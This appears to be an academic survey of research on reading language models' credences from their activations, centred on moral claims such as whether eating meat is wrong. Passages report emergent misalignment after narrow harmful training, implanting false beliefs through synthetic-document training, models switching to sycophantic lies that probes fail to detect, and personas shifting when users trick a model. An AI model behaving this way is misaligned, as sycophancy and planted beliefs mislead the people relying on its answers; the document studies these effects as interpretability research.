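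In tests on 16 models with about 3 to 14 billion weights, ordinary true-or-false probes often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The three-way probe did better, including on subjects it was not fitted on. The directions for truth and falsehood were not exact opposites, which undermines the practice of treating a low truth score as a high falsehood score. In steering tests, the three-way probe's truth direction changed the probability of the correct word, relative to a random one, more than the difference-of-means direction did (0.44 against 0.16 on a standardised scale).

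This is good evidence that one number can hide the difference between rejecting a statement and having no information about it. It is weaker evidence that the models represent having no view, because a probe could instead be detecting the strange names in the invented statements. The paper acknowledges that these statements need further validation. The conformal prediction guarantee does not solve the problem with labels either, because it concerns how often the prediction includes the label the researchers assigned. Most importantly, "eating meat is wrong" contains only familiar words, so a probe that recognises unfamiliar content would not identify it as a claim on which the model has no view.

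In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) used the same kind of probe to test how stable classifications are. They began with true statements that the probe or the model had accepted as true. Then they treated some invented or fictional statements as true, such as that Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean, and counted how many of the original statements were no longer accepted as true. They did this for the probe by changing its training labels and refitting it, and for the model by putting 100 of the statements before the question as background.

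Across 21 models, the median share of statements that lost their status was below 0.08 for the probe in every subject, but often above 0.5 for the models' answers. With invented statements about cities, for example, the median for the answers was 0.51 or 0.53, depending on how the names were constructed, and with fictional ones it was 0.27.

When Dies and colleagues refitted the probe, the activations for the test statements did not change, because the model had not read anything new. The low figure therefore shows that the probe is robust to different labels. It does not show that models have stable internal beliefs but give unstable answers. To compare internal and external stability, one would have to put the 100 statements in the prompt and read the activations with a fixed probe.

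### Probes for whether the model knows

Some probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. To train one, Teplica and colleagues had a model answer each question 32 times and recorded the proportion of correct answers. If the model was right 47% of the time, the probe should output 0.47 from the activations at the end of the question, before the model starts to answer. The researchers then disabled or restored parts of eight models. Mostly the same parts affected both the accuracy of the answers and the probe's output, which suggests that models do not have a separate mechanism for estimating confidence, at least when recalling facts.

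*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) fitted similar probes on trivia questions for models with 7 to 70 billion weights. The probes also worked on other sets of factual questions and predicted correct answers better than the models' stated confidence did. The probe's score was usually low when a model replied "I don't know", which makes it more plausible that the probes detect something like confidence.

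Linear probes do less well when a model reasons at length. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a linear probe on GPT-OSS-20B had an AUROC of 0.64 when the model used a high level of reasoning. A non-linear probe reached 0.76, so part of the signal remained but no longer lay along a single direction.

Even a perfect probe for whether a model's answer is correct would not give the model's credence in a particular proposition. Suppose a well-calibrated model always gives the answer it finds more likely. If its credence in a claim is 0.2, it will say "no" and have a 0.8 chance of being right. If its credence is 0.8, it will say "yes" and have the same chance of being right, so the probe would output 0.8 in both cases.

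### When the two numbers disagree

A probe and a model's output can give different numbers for the same claim. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of asking whether the singer Sting is a police officer. The model assigns a probability of 0.70 to "yes" and 0.20 to "no", so the shortcut of Hofweber and colleagues yields a credence of 0.78. A probe gives "yes" only a 0.1 chance of being correct. One possible interpretation is that the model knows the answer and is lying.

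Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities given by probes and by outputs in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. In most disagreements, at least one of the two probabilities was close to 0.5. Cases where the probe was confidently right and the output confidently wrong were common in only one set, where the probes also made many errors. The probes were more accurate overall, but much of their advantage came from better calibration on uncertain answers. For GPT-J on science questions, the probe was 88.6% accurate and the output 84.1%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained some information that the other lacked.

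The comparison also favoured the probes because they, unlike the models, had learned from labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, its outputs beat the probes on two of the three sets.

Later studies have found similar gaps in newer models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares a probe with the probabilities that a forecasting model states at the end of its reasoning. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.044 for the probe and 0.093 for the stated probabilities. Stated probabilities above 0.5 were too high. The activations therefore contain information that could improve the forecasts. But the researchers trained the probe to predict correctness, so its results don't establish that the model was internally less confident than its stated probabilities implied.

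Stated confidence seems to be the least reliable of the three measures. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that across 30 models it was only weakly associated with confidence computed from token probabilities. Models trained to follow instructions often stated higher confidence and were worse calibrated. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with probe scores and measures of the model's behaviour, while those two agreed moderately with each other. Their agreement gives some support to reading credences from activations, because two different methods are less likely to share the same error.

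When a probe and an output disagree, we need a reason to call one of them the credence. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) describes two probes fitted on the same model, one to predict the correct answer and the other to predict the answer the model would choose. The activations contained both kinds of information, and the two often diverged. A functionalist should prefer whichever signal also guides the model's advice and inferences, which researchers could test by steering the model along each probe's direction. For moral questions, they could fit only the second probe without taking a side, because fitting the first requires labelling some answers as correct.

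## Whether the state belongs to the model, a persona or a context

Suppose a probe gives 0.7 for "eating meat is wrong", and the model's advice and inferences fit that number. But the user may have asked the model to speak as a Jain monk, or to draft a leaflet for an animal charity. The 0.7 might then be the monk's credence, or a working assumption for the leaflet. In the next conversation, the probe might give 0.2 even though the model's weights are the same.

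### One network, many characters

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that models learn to simulate many characters during pre-training, and that post-training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On their account, a chatbot user is talking to something like a character in a story the model writes. A question about what the chatbot believes about meat would then be a question about the Assistant.

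In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) compare several views of which entity would have a language model's mental states. One candidate is the model itself, meaning its architecture and weights. Chalmers rejects it, partly because the weights don't change during a conversation and partly because they produce very different behaviour in different conversations. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation, regardless of the hardware. Chalmers prefers the thread, which continues even if the company switches the conversation to a different model.

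Beckmann and Butlin think the virtual instance is a better candidate than the thread because attention carries internal representations forward. When Claude wrote a line to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the line began and influenced each word leading up to the rhyme. A different model taking over after "His hunger" would receive only the text and might end the line with "habit" instead. A credence formed early in the conversation would also disappear at the switch, unless the new model happened to form the same one.

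They also defend two candidates based on personas: a persona within one conversation, and a persona across all the conversations in which the model adopts it. They define a persona as a stable, recognisable profile with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. Persona-based views would explain how a conversation can seem to gain a new speaker when a user tricks the model into abandoning its usual behaviour.

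The candidates lead to different predictions. If the credence about meat belongs to the model, the reading should stay the same whichever character the model plays. If the credence belongs to the Assistant, the reading should be stable whenever the Assistant is speaking but could change when the model plays the monk. If it belongs to a virtual instance, the reading may differ from one conversation to the next.

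The active character isn't always obvious. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) recorded activations while a model played various characters, and found a direction that separates the Assistant from the others. In a conversation with a simulated user in emotional distress, the activations of Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant's end of that direction.

### When the reading follows the role

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, tested whether truth readings drift too. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and fitted a direction to the activations at the answer token. Their measure was the sum over all questions of

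φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻),

where φ is the probe's score, a⁺ the factual answer to question q and a⁻ the other answer. A negative total means that the probe now favours the false answers.

Telling the model that it was "opposite day" and showing it two reversed answers made the measure negative. A direction fitted on ethical questions also reversed. These directions may have tracked only which answer was appropriate, a problem that also appears when models flatter users. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day examples to the training set and refitted the factual direction, so that it had to work in both settings.

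They then replayed two conversations, one about the model's consciousness and one in which the model praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. Readings hardly changed for general science questions but reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the readings switched back and forth with the side being argued. Science-fiction stories had much weaker effects. The reversals were also weaker in the 12-billion-weight version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-weight version showed little change.

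Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model was playing a role and that its underlying knowledge had not changed. Beckmann and Butlin take the same results to suggest that the truth direction is relative to a persona and marks what the current character treats as true. A more deflationary possibility is that the direction partly tracks whether an answer fits what the speaker has already said, since the readings came from the words "Yes" and "No" in the model's own turn. The opposite-day examples rule out only one version of this explanation. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that they did not verify that the model uses the readings at that position.

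### Darwin and the aether

Historical characters allow a sharper test because their beliefs differ from the model's on settled facts. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black studied ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five character types, such as a 1930s radio engineer. For each character, they generated 120 "era-believed" statements, false claims that the character would probably have accepted, such as Darwin's that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They also generated 120 "era-false" statements, false claims on similar topics that the character would have rejected. If the model adopts the character's beliefs, the readings should rise for the era-believed statements but not for the era-false ones.

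The researchers induced the characters in four ways. The lightest was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In the second, they put up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life in the prompt without naming the character. In the third, they trained the model on 300 answers in the character's voice. The most intensive, Open Character Training, starts from a short written constitution describing the character's voice and worldview. The researchers trained the model to prefer responses that fit the constitution over its own out-of-character responses, and then trained it on the character's descriptions of itself. They also used a fifth intervention, emergent misalignment, which does not involve a historical character and is explained below.

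To compare models, Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled each probe's scores:

z = (s − m_F) / (m_T − m_F),

where s is the score of a statement and m_F and m_T are the average scores of known false and true statements. A typical falsehood gets 0 and a typical truth gets 1. The "lift" is the rise in z for the relevant false statements after the intervention.

They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, they presented a false claim as the model's own statement, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

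| Intervention | Lift in probe score | Claims defended | Later answers consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on in-character answers | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Training on a written constitution | +0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After training on in-character answers, the models stayed in character for 98% of questions about their identity, and a system prompt alone produced 100%. But after the training, falsehoods believed in the characters' era still had an average z of only 0.43, compared with 0.86 for truths the characters would have accepted. When challenged, the models often withdrew the false claim without dropping the character.

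Llama also seems to represent what a character would accept separately from what is true. A probe trained to distinguish statements that people of an era believed from ones they thought false was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost exactly perpendicular to the truth direction. This is good evidence that a model can represent Darwin's opinions without adopting them, and it suggests that the truth direction depends less on the persona than Beckmann and Butlin propose.

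The lighter methods had some effect. Putting biographical questions and answers in the prompt raised the probe's raw scores for era-believed statements by 0.88 relative to era-false ones. But the gain was still 0.67 when the biographical facts came from other characters, and 0.33 with encyclopaedia-style facts, so much of the effect had little to do with the particular character.

### Emergent misalignment

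Emergent misalignment happens when training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in general. Beckmann and Butlin describe a case in which researchers trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. Asked whom it would invite to dinner, the model named Hitler. The training probably didn't teach it opinions about dinner guests. Beckmann and Butlin think that the opinions were already available in the weights, and that training pushed the activations along an existing "evil" direction because this was easier than learning the narrow behaviour alone. Adding activation along that direction produces misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppresses them.

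Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on bad medical advice, after which 6% of its answers to open-ended questions were misaligned, compared with none before. The rise of 0.28 is an average for two kinds of historical falsehood: denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The rise was only 0.01 for ordinary factual errors. It was also small for statements the researchers labelled as moral falsehoods: 0.05 for a set that included "Torturing animals for entertainment is morally acceptable" and 0.03 for endorsements of violence. Either the model's moral assessments barely changed or a direction fitted on factual sentences does not capture them well.

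Emergent misalignment scores well above constitution training on the probe but slightly below it on defence rate. One reason is that the two measures cover different statements. The 56% defence rate comes from all thirteen categories Sturgeon and colleagues tested, including ordinary factual errors, which the misaligned model also defended at a high rate. Across the categories, the lift did not significantly predict how often the model defended a claim. Emergent misalignment therefore seems to have made the model generally more likely to defend false claims it had made. The model defended true statements less often, 35% of the time.

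Constitution training may have raised the defence rate for a different reason. It rewards in-character responses over out-of-character ones, so the model may have learned to defend claims as part of playing the character. The effect was selective, since these models defended only 13.5% of era-false claims. They also denied true modern claims 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model, which suggests that the training changed more than their style.

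The lifts are hard to compare. The 0.124 for constitution training comes from layer 30 and is the gain of era-believed statements over era-false ones. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from layer 56 and doesn't include such a subtraction. At layer 56, the gain for constitution training was 0.201.

Training had also rotated the truth direction. The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine similarity,

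cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|),

where |u| is the length of u. It is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. Between the original truth direction and one fitted after training, it was 0.58 for emergent misalignment and 0.40 for constitution training. For training on in-character answers, it was 0.82 in the comparison with constitution training and 0.97 in a separate analysis at layer 30. A probe fitted on the original model might therefore misread the trained one. A new probe avoids this problem, but it may pick up something other than truth.

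Sturgeon and colleagues tried both. With the original probe and scale, the lift for denials of atrocities after emergent misalignment increased from 0.29 to 0.48, while the gain at layer 56 for constitution training fell from 0.201 to about 0.04. That gain rose to 0.39 when they kept the original direction but recalculated m_F and m_T for the trained model. The gain for the same trained models can therefore be 0.04, 0.20 or 0.39, depending on the probe and scale. The evidence that in-character training and emergent misalignment differ is much stronger than the evidence for where constitution training falls between them.

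Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly reshapes a worldview. Beckmann and Butlin's account implies that emergent misalignment also selects a persona, an evil one. Researchers could test this by subtracting the evil direction and reading the truth direction again. If the readings for denials of atrocities fell back to normal, the high readings would seem to belong to the persona. If they stayed high while the model behaved well, the change would seem to lie deeper than the persona.

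### Beliefs implanted by training

Training can also change what a model treats as true without giving it a character to play. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, such as that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a system prompt written to be as convincing as possible, direct edits to the weights, and further training on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbooks, written as if the claim were true.

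Slocum and colleagues then gave the model tasks that involved the claim only indirectly, such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Both the prompted and the document-trained models usually relied on the implanted claims, but direct edits to the weights worked poorly. The researchers also challenged the models by telling them that they had just learned something false and should reason from first principles, and by having another model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted models often gave the claim up, but the document-trained models mostly kept it unless it was blatantly false.

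An ordinary truth probe did not detect this difference. It classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false, whether the claims came from a prompt or from training. This need not conflict with the small effect of role-play on Sturgeon and colleagues' readings. A credence should respond to a prompt that argues for a claim, since that gives the model something like testimony, but not to an instruction to be Darwin, which gives it no reason to think that the aether exists.

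Slocum and colleagues also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths and also worked on a subject left out of the search. Such a direction identified most of the falsehoods, but it missed the most plausible ones that document training had implanted, including all those about events after the model's original training data ended. Even where the direction worked, it didn't prove disbelief, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise and the direction may reflect that instead.

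In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) implanted beliefs about people by training copies of Qwen3-32B, each on documents describing one of four fictional worlds. In these worlds, users of AI chatbots mainly want to help others, exploit others, pursue legitimate goals of their own, or just finish a task. The documents covered the same tasks and settings in every world. The researchers fitted a truth direction on the original model, using sentences about cities and Spanish translations, and applied it unchanged to each copy. In each copy, claims from its own world scored as truer along this direction than claims from the other worlds. The result held when the researchers negated the claims, which makes it harder to attribute to familiar wording.

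The implanted beliefs affected behaviour towards people in general. In a trust game, a model starts with $10 and can send part of it to another player, who receives three times that amount and may return some. After seeing ten exchanges in which the other player had returned little, the copies from the exploitative world sent an average of $0.08 to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. One would expect this from a belief about people's motives. Expectations and choices were less closely linked in another model, OLMo, whose copies from the exploitative world expected slightly more money back than those from the helpful world but sent less.

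Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the training had only moved the model towards a different persona. The exploitative-world copies had drifted furthest from the Assistant, but limiting the drift did not change how often copies endorsed the claims of their own world. Along with the synthetic-document results, this suggests that some belief-like states persist across conversations and changes of persona. It would then be natural to look for them in the weights, even if the model as a whole is too inconsistent to count as a believer.

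### Belief, acceptance and fragments

A state that represents a claim as true in one conversation might not be a belief. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that probes cannot currently distinguish belief from acceptance, a notion they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Someone accepts a claim when they treat it as a good enough basis for action in some context, whether or not they believe it. A caterer who doesn't know the guests may accept that all of them are vegetarian when planning the menu, because serving meat to vegetarians would be worse than serving vegetarian food to people who eat meat. The caterer reasons from the claim, keeps the plan consistent with it and buys food accordingly. An acceptance could therefore pass Herrmann and Levinstein's tests of coherence and use.

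Friedman and Duede say that beliefs respond to evidence and do not depend on context, whereas acceptances vary with practical stakes. If the caterer learns that leftover food costs nothing and that hungry guests will complain, they may stop planning on the assumption even though they have no new evidence against it.

Fragmented belief raises a similar problem. Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo argue that what someone believes can depend on the context in which the information is needed. Slocum and colleagues found a possible example in a model they had trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model used the law to solve physics problems but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. A reading of the model's internal state during only one of these tasks would be incomplete.

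| State | When the stakes change | When new evidence appears | When the context changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | It stays the same. | It changes to fit the evidence. | It stays the same. |
| Acceptance | It may disappear. | It may stay if the claim remains useful to assume. | It often disappears. |
| Fragmented belief | It stays the same within a context. | It changes, perhaps only in that context. | A different belief may take over. |

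Friedman and Duede recommend starting from behaviour and varying the model's training and standing instructions, the prompt, the tools it can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it sees. They want severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if it lacked the trait in question. As an example, they cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues, who asked models whether to ban single-use plastics and then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about such issues, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that one can report this result without deciding whether the models believe anything.

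A representationalist can reply that researchers can run probes in all of these contexts too, not just on isolated sentences. Probes could show whether an internal state changes when the stakes change or only when the evidence does. Friedman and Duede allow for this when they call existing methods inadequate "at least currently, if not necessarily".

The persona results partly support the reply. Sturgeon and colleagues could tell fluent role-play from a change in what the model represents as true by probing the same kinds of statements under different interventions. Probe scores also predicted behaviour to some extent. The models trained on in-character answers defended statements about 7% of the time when the score was one standard deviation below average, and 27% of the time when it was one standard deviation above. But within a category, scores did not predict which statements the misaligned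 model would defend, and the behavioural tests had already revealed the role-play without any probe.

None of these experiments varied the practical stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, so they do not show that probes can distinguish belief from acceptance. Such a test could start with the prompted claims in Slocum and colleagues' study, which the probe classified as true before any challenge and the models often gave up afterwards. If the probe's readings fell when only the model's task changed, acceptance would be the better description. If they fell only after good counterarguments, the model might have believed the claims because of the prompt.

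For the claim about meat, a researcher could tell the model that its answer will determine either one dinner or every school menu in a city, add arguments on either side, and read the activations each time. The researcher would also have to check that the direction still tracks truth in each setting. This would require sentences about the ethics of eating meat whose truth nobody disputes, which are hard to find. Sentences about capital cities would not be enough, because in Lampinen and colleagues' conversations the readings for general facts stayed normal while those for the topic under discussion reversed.

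## What probes find when the sentences are moral

Researchers have fitted probes to moral sentences, mostly ones on which nearly everyone agrees. What such a probe detects depends on how the two groups of sentences it was trained to tell apart differ. It might detect whether a text is about morality, which moral theme it raises, whether people commonly condemn the act it describes, or whether a moral proposition is true. Only a probe of the last kind could be measuring a model's credence that eating meat is wrong.

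| Property | Training contrast | Expected scores for "Eating meat is wrong" and "Eating meat is not wrong" |
|---|---|---|
| Moral topic | "She lied to her dying father" against "She wrote to her retired uncle" | Both high |
| Moral theme | Cruelty to a dog against disloyalty to a friend | Both high for harm |
| Common condemnation | Lying to a jury against telling it the truth | Both middling, because opinion is divided |
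| Moral truth | True moral claims against false ones | One high and one low, or both middling if the model is unsure |

A probe that gives both sentences about meat a high score is not measuring a verdict. It is much harder to tell whether a probe measures common condemnation or moral truth, because the two coincide on uncontroversial claims.

### Moral topics and themes

According to Moral Foundations Theory, from social psychology, people's moral judgements draw on a few basic concerns. In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained a probe for each of six concerns in small base models from the OLMo family: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The training data for each probe was 32 pairs of sentences, each made up of a moral sentence and a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. All six probes reached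 100% accuracy at their best layer.

The six moral directions overlapped somewhat, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26. Six probes built the same way for non-moral properties, such as tense, formality and sentiment, averaged 0.013. The moral themes therefore share something that these other properties do not. It may be emotional charge, since a sentence about cruelty or betrayal is usually more upsetting than its neutral counterpart. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this possibility and suggests a control with emotional but non-moral sentences, which nobody has yet run on these models.

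Reblitz-Richardson also fitted probes to short dilemmas in which two concerns conflict. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. The 15 probes, one for each pair of concerns, averaged 94.2% accuracy. But each was tested on only about four items, and the average counts each probe's accuracy at the best of 16 layers. Guessing gets all four items right once in 16 attempts on average, so picking the best layer could raise the average a lot.

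The directions for the two concerns in a dilemma together accounted for about 12% of the dilemma's own direction, compared with 4% for unrelated pairs of concerns. The two directions contributed about equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the conflict rather than a resolved judgement. The experiment cannot show that, because the probes learned to tell dilemmas from neutral text. A model that firmly sided with either the nurse or the hospital could give the same result.

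*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) isolates themes better by comparing scenarios that violate one concern with scenarios that violate other concerns or merely break social conventions. A direction therefore could not succeed just by detecting that something bad had happened. The study covered 14 models with 7 to 70 billion weights and five of the six concerns, leaving out liberty. In the base models, the directions also separated Reddit posts that people had labelled by theme from a baseline, with an AUROC above 0.55 for every model and concern. That threshold is low, since chance is 0.5.

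In 68 of 70 combinations of model and moral concern, steering along these directions changed the model's ratings on a standard moral questionnaire roughly in proportion to the strength of the steering. The models apparently use the directions, although Yu and colleagues chose the layer at which steering worked best. A model with a stronger concern for care might be more likely to condemn eating meat, but you can't tell from the direction for care whether the model condemns it.

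### Everyday acts and five kinds of truth

To get closer to moral truth, researchers have to contrast right answers with wrong ones. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. They had a language model write roughly 1,200 sentences for each of the first four kinds, half of them true. For the ethical kind, they took 4,000 short items from ETHICS, a public test set. Their main probes were logistic regressions on layer 33 activations from Llama-3.3-70B.

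The ethical items describe everyday acts, such as "I told the jury the correct information", and their labels record whether people commonly approve of the act. Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei report in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* that the ETHICS team hired English-speaking annotators in the United States, Canada and Britain, and discarded items on which too few of them agreed. A filter like that tends to remove contested questions, such as whether eating meat is wrong.

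The ethical items also had a different format. For the other four kinds, the user said "Please tell me a fact" and the model's turn contained the sentence. For ethics, the user described an act and the model's turn was either "This is wrong" or "This is not wrong". The item counted as true if that reply matched the annotators' judgement.

Despite these differences, probes fitted on any of the five kinds worked well on the other four. The transfer from facts to ethics is the most interesting because a probe fitted on facts was fitted without moral labels. This transfer suggests that the model marks an acceptable moral verdict in partly the same way as a true factual statement. But nearly everyone accepts both, so the shared property could again be common acceptance.

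Ying and colleagues could predict how well a probe would transfer by comparing directions with a weighted version of cosine similarity:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv).

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which gives more weight to dimensions along which they vary more. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they look almost opposite. Their weighted similarity is 91/109 ≈ 0.83, because they rank most activations in nearly the same order. The weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The low cosine similarities that Sturgeon and colleagues found after training may therefore exaggerate how much the truth direction had changed.

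### Where the truth probes fail

The probes did little better than guessing on two kinds of dishonest answer, one of which was sycophantic. Ying and colleagues asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user with impressive credentials had endorsed a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. Probes fitted on the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these lies. Such probes might also fail to detect when a model tells a cattle farmer, just to please them, that eating meat is fine.

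Post-training seems to make the problem worse. Probes fitted on ordinary true and false statements reached 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the assistant version.

The AUROC was also about 0.55 for "expectation-inverted" answers. For these, the user asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a true statement broke the request and counted as a lie. A probe would have an AUROC of 0 on this test if it tracked only literal truth, and 1 if it tracked only compliance with the request. These probes did neither, so the request must have disturbed the ordering they give in neutral settings.

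When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets, it did well on each of them. They conclude that the model has both general and narrow truth directions, and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find the general ones. This conclusion calls for caution because, as they acknowledge, a joint probe can also succeed by adding up narrow directions. If a model represented the truth of factual statements along (1, 0) and of moral ones along (0, 1), a probe along (1, 1) could classify both, even though the model had no direction common to both. A second reason for caution is that the joint probe must give true statements low scores when the user has asked for false ones, so it cannot be tracking literal truth.

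The evidence for the narrower directions is good. Ying and colleagues repeatedly fitted a probe and removed its direction from the activations. After removing the directions that several kinds of truth shared, they still found directions that worked for one kind and were close to chance on most others.

In another test, Ying and colleagues erased everything a linear probe could use to predict one kind of truth, then fitted new probes for the rest. Each new probe was still accurate on its own kind, but many no longer transferred to some of the others. A probe can therefore classify facts about geography without using whatever distinguishes approved from condemned acts. From the pattern of failures, they estimated which datasets share directions. Most of the groups they found had three to six members, and one consisted of ethical, definitional and logical truth. These three may share a direction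 because a claim like "lying under oath is wrong" almost follows from the meanings of its words. But the researchers inferred the group from a statistical model of the probes' results, and nobody has isolated the direction itself.

Ying and colleagues tested steering only on factual questions and only in Llama-3.1-8B. They took 1,024 questions, paired each correct answer a⁺ with a wrong answer a⁻ of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

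log P(a⁺) − log P(a⁻).

Directions specific to one dataset raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. If these are natural logarithms, the dataset-specific directions made the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one, and the general direction made it about 7% less likely. The effects are small, and they are evidence against treating the general direction as the model's record of what is true. Nobody steered the model on an ethical question, so the experiment does not show whether the ethical directions affect the model's moral judgments.

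### Searching without moral labels

Methods that need no labels look attractive for ethics because researchers would not have to decide which moral claims are true. In *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied one such method, the contrast-consistent search of Burns and colleagues, to 16 models with up to 9 billion weights. They used pairs of harmful and safe sentences, such as "Women are too emotional to lead" and "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and added "Yes" or "No" to each. The probes separated harmful from safe sentences with at least 75% accuracy at 28% of the layers in models with at least 2 billion weights, but at only 1.6% of the layers in smaller models.

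Levinstein and Herrmann had found that this method could end up detecting the word "not". Sadiekh and colleagues guarded against that with a dataset in which "not" appears in 53% of the harmful sentences and 48% of the safe ones. A probe that detected only the word would be right about 53% of the time.

They also measured how far a probe contradicts itself:

C = p(S⁺) · p(H⁺) + p(S⁻) · p(H⁻),

where S and H are the safe and harmful sentences, and the signs stand for "Yes" and "No". A probe that gives 0.9 to the answers favouring the safe sentence and 0.1 to the others has C = 0.18. A probe that returns 0.5 for everything has C = 0.5. At the layers of the larger models that reached 75% accuracy, the median was 0.41, which is closer to the probe that returns 0.5 for everything. The probes mostly put the sentences on the correct side of the threshold, but they rarely gave clearly opposite scores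 to the two sentences in a pair. Sadiekh and colleagues themselves warn that the scores are not probabilities in the classical sense.

This result should be grouped with those about common condemnation, although people condemn these sentences for what they assert rather than for an act they describe. Many of the harmful sentences are also factually false. The probe could be detecting falsehood, offensiveness or social disapproval, and none of these would determine its score for the claim about meat.

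Alizadeh and colleagues used a different method, internal coherence maximisation, which works with the model's output probabilities and does not examine activations. It searches for a set of "true" and "false" labels yᵢ for the claims xᵢ that makes

Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labels)

as large as possible, with a penalty for logical contradictions. The search starts from a few random labels, proposes changes, and keeps those that raise the total. Occasionally it also keeps a change that lowers the total.

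The resulting labels matched human judgements at least 81% of the time for all four base models on a sample from Norm Bank, a collection of crowdsourced moral judgements. On the everyday acts in ETHICS, the labels were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked directly, at 86% versus 65% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% versus 67% for Mistral 7B. Accuracy was lower, at 60% for both models, on questions about which of two outcomes is more pleasant.

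Coherence alone cannot explain this agreement, because a cruel morality could be just as coherent as the crowd's. The search probably finds the crowd's verdicts because a model trained on human writing predicts those verdicts best. The search would probably find them whether the model represents them as true or only as what people say.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested moral claims, such as that poor people should have the right to own property. Their method made errors on 4.1% of statements about human rights, compared with about 12% when they asked the base models directly. But any failure to affirm a right counts as an error, so a method that tended to answer "true" to everything would also do well.

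### How stable the verdicts are

A model with a settled moral credence should give the same verdict when only morally irrelevant details change. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tested this with 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a conflict. Changing a trivial detail, or adding or removing a sentence, altered 7.5% of four models' verdicts, about as many as changed when the models judged the same post again. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3%.

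The format of the task mattered too. Verdicts from different structured formats agreed 67.6% of the time, even though the formats differed only in where the instructions appeared or whether the explanation came before the verdict. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave no instruction to judge, the share of responses that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2% to 9.2%. Without that instruction, the models gave free-form advice and another model had to infer the verdicts, so this comparison is rougher. The four models, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have since been superseded. A set of reasoning models from the same period changed 19.4% of their verdicts when the format changed.

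Some of this instability is compatible with credences. Verdicts changed more often on posts where a model had already given different answers to identical prompts. If a model's credence that the narrator is at fault is 0.52, a much smaller shift will change its verdict than if its credence is 0.95. But retelling the same facts from a different point of view should not shift the credence at all. Third-person retellings also made the models' explanations slightly less hedged, so a phrase like "quite unsure" may partly reflect how the user told the story.

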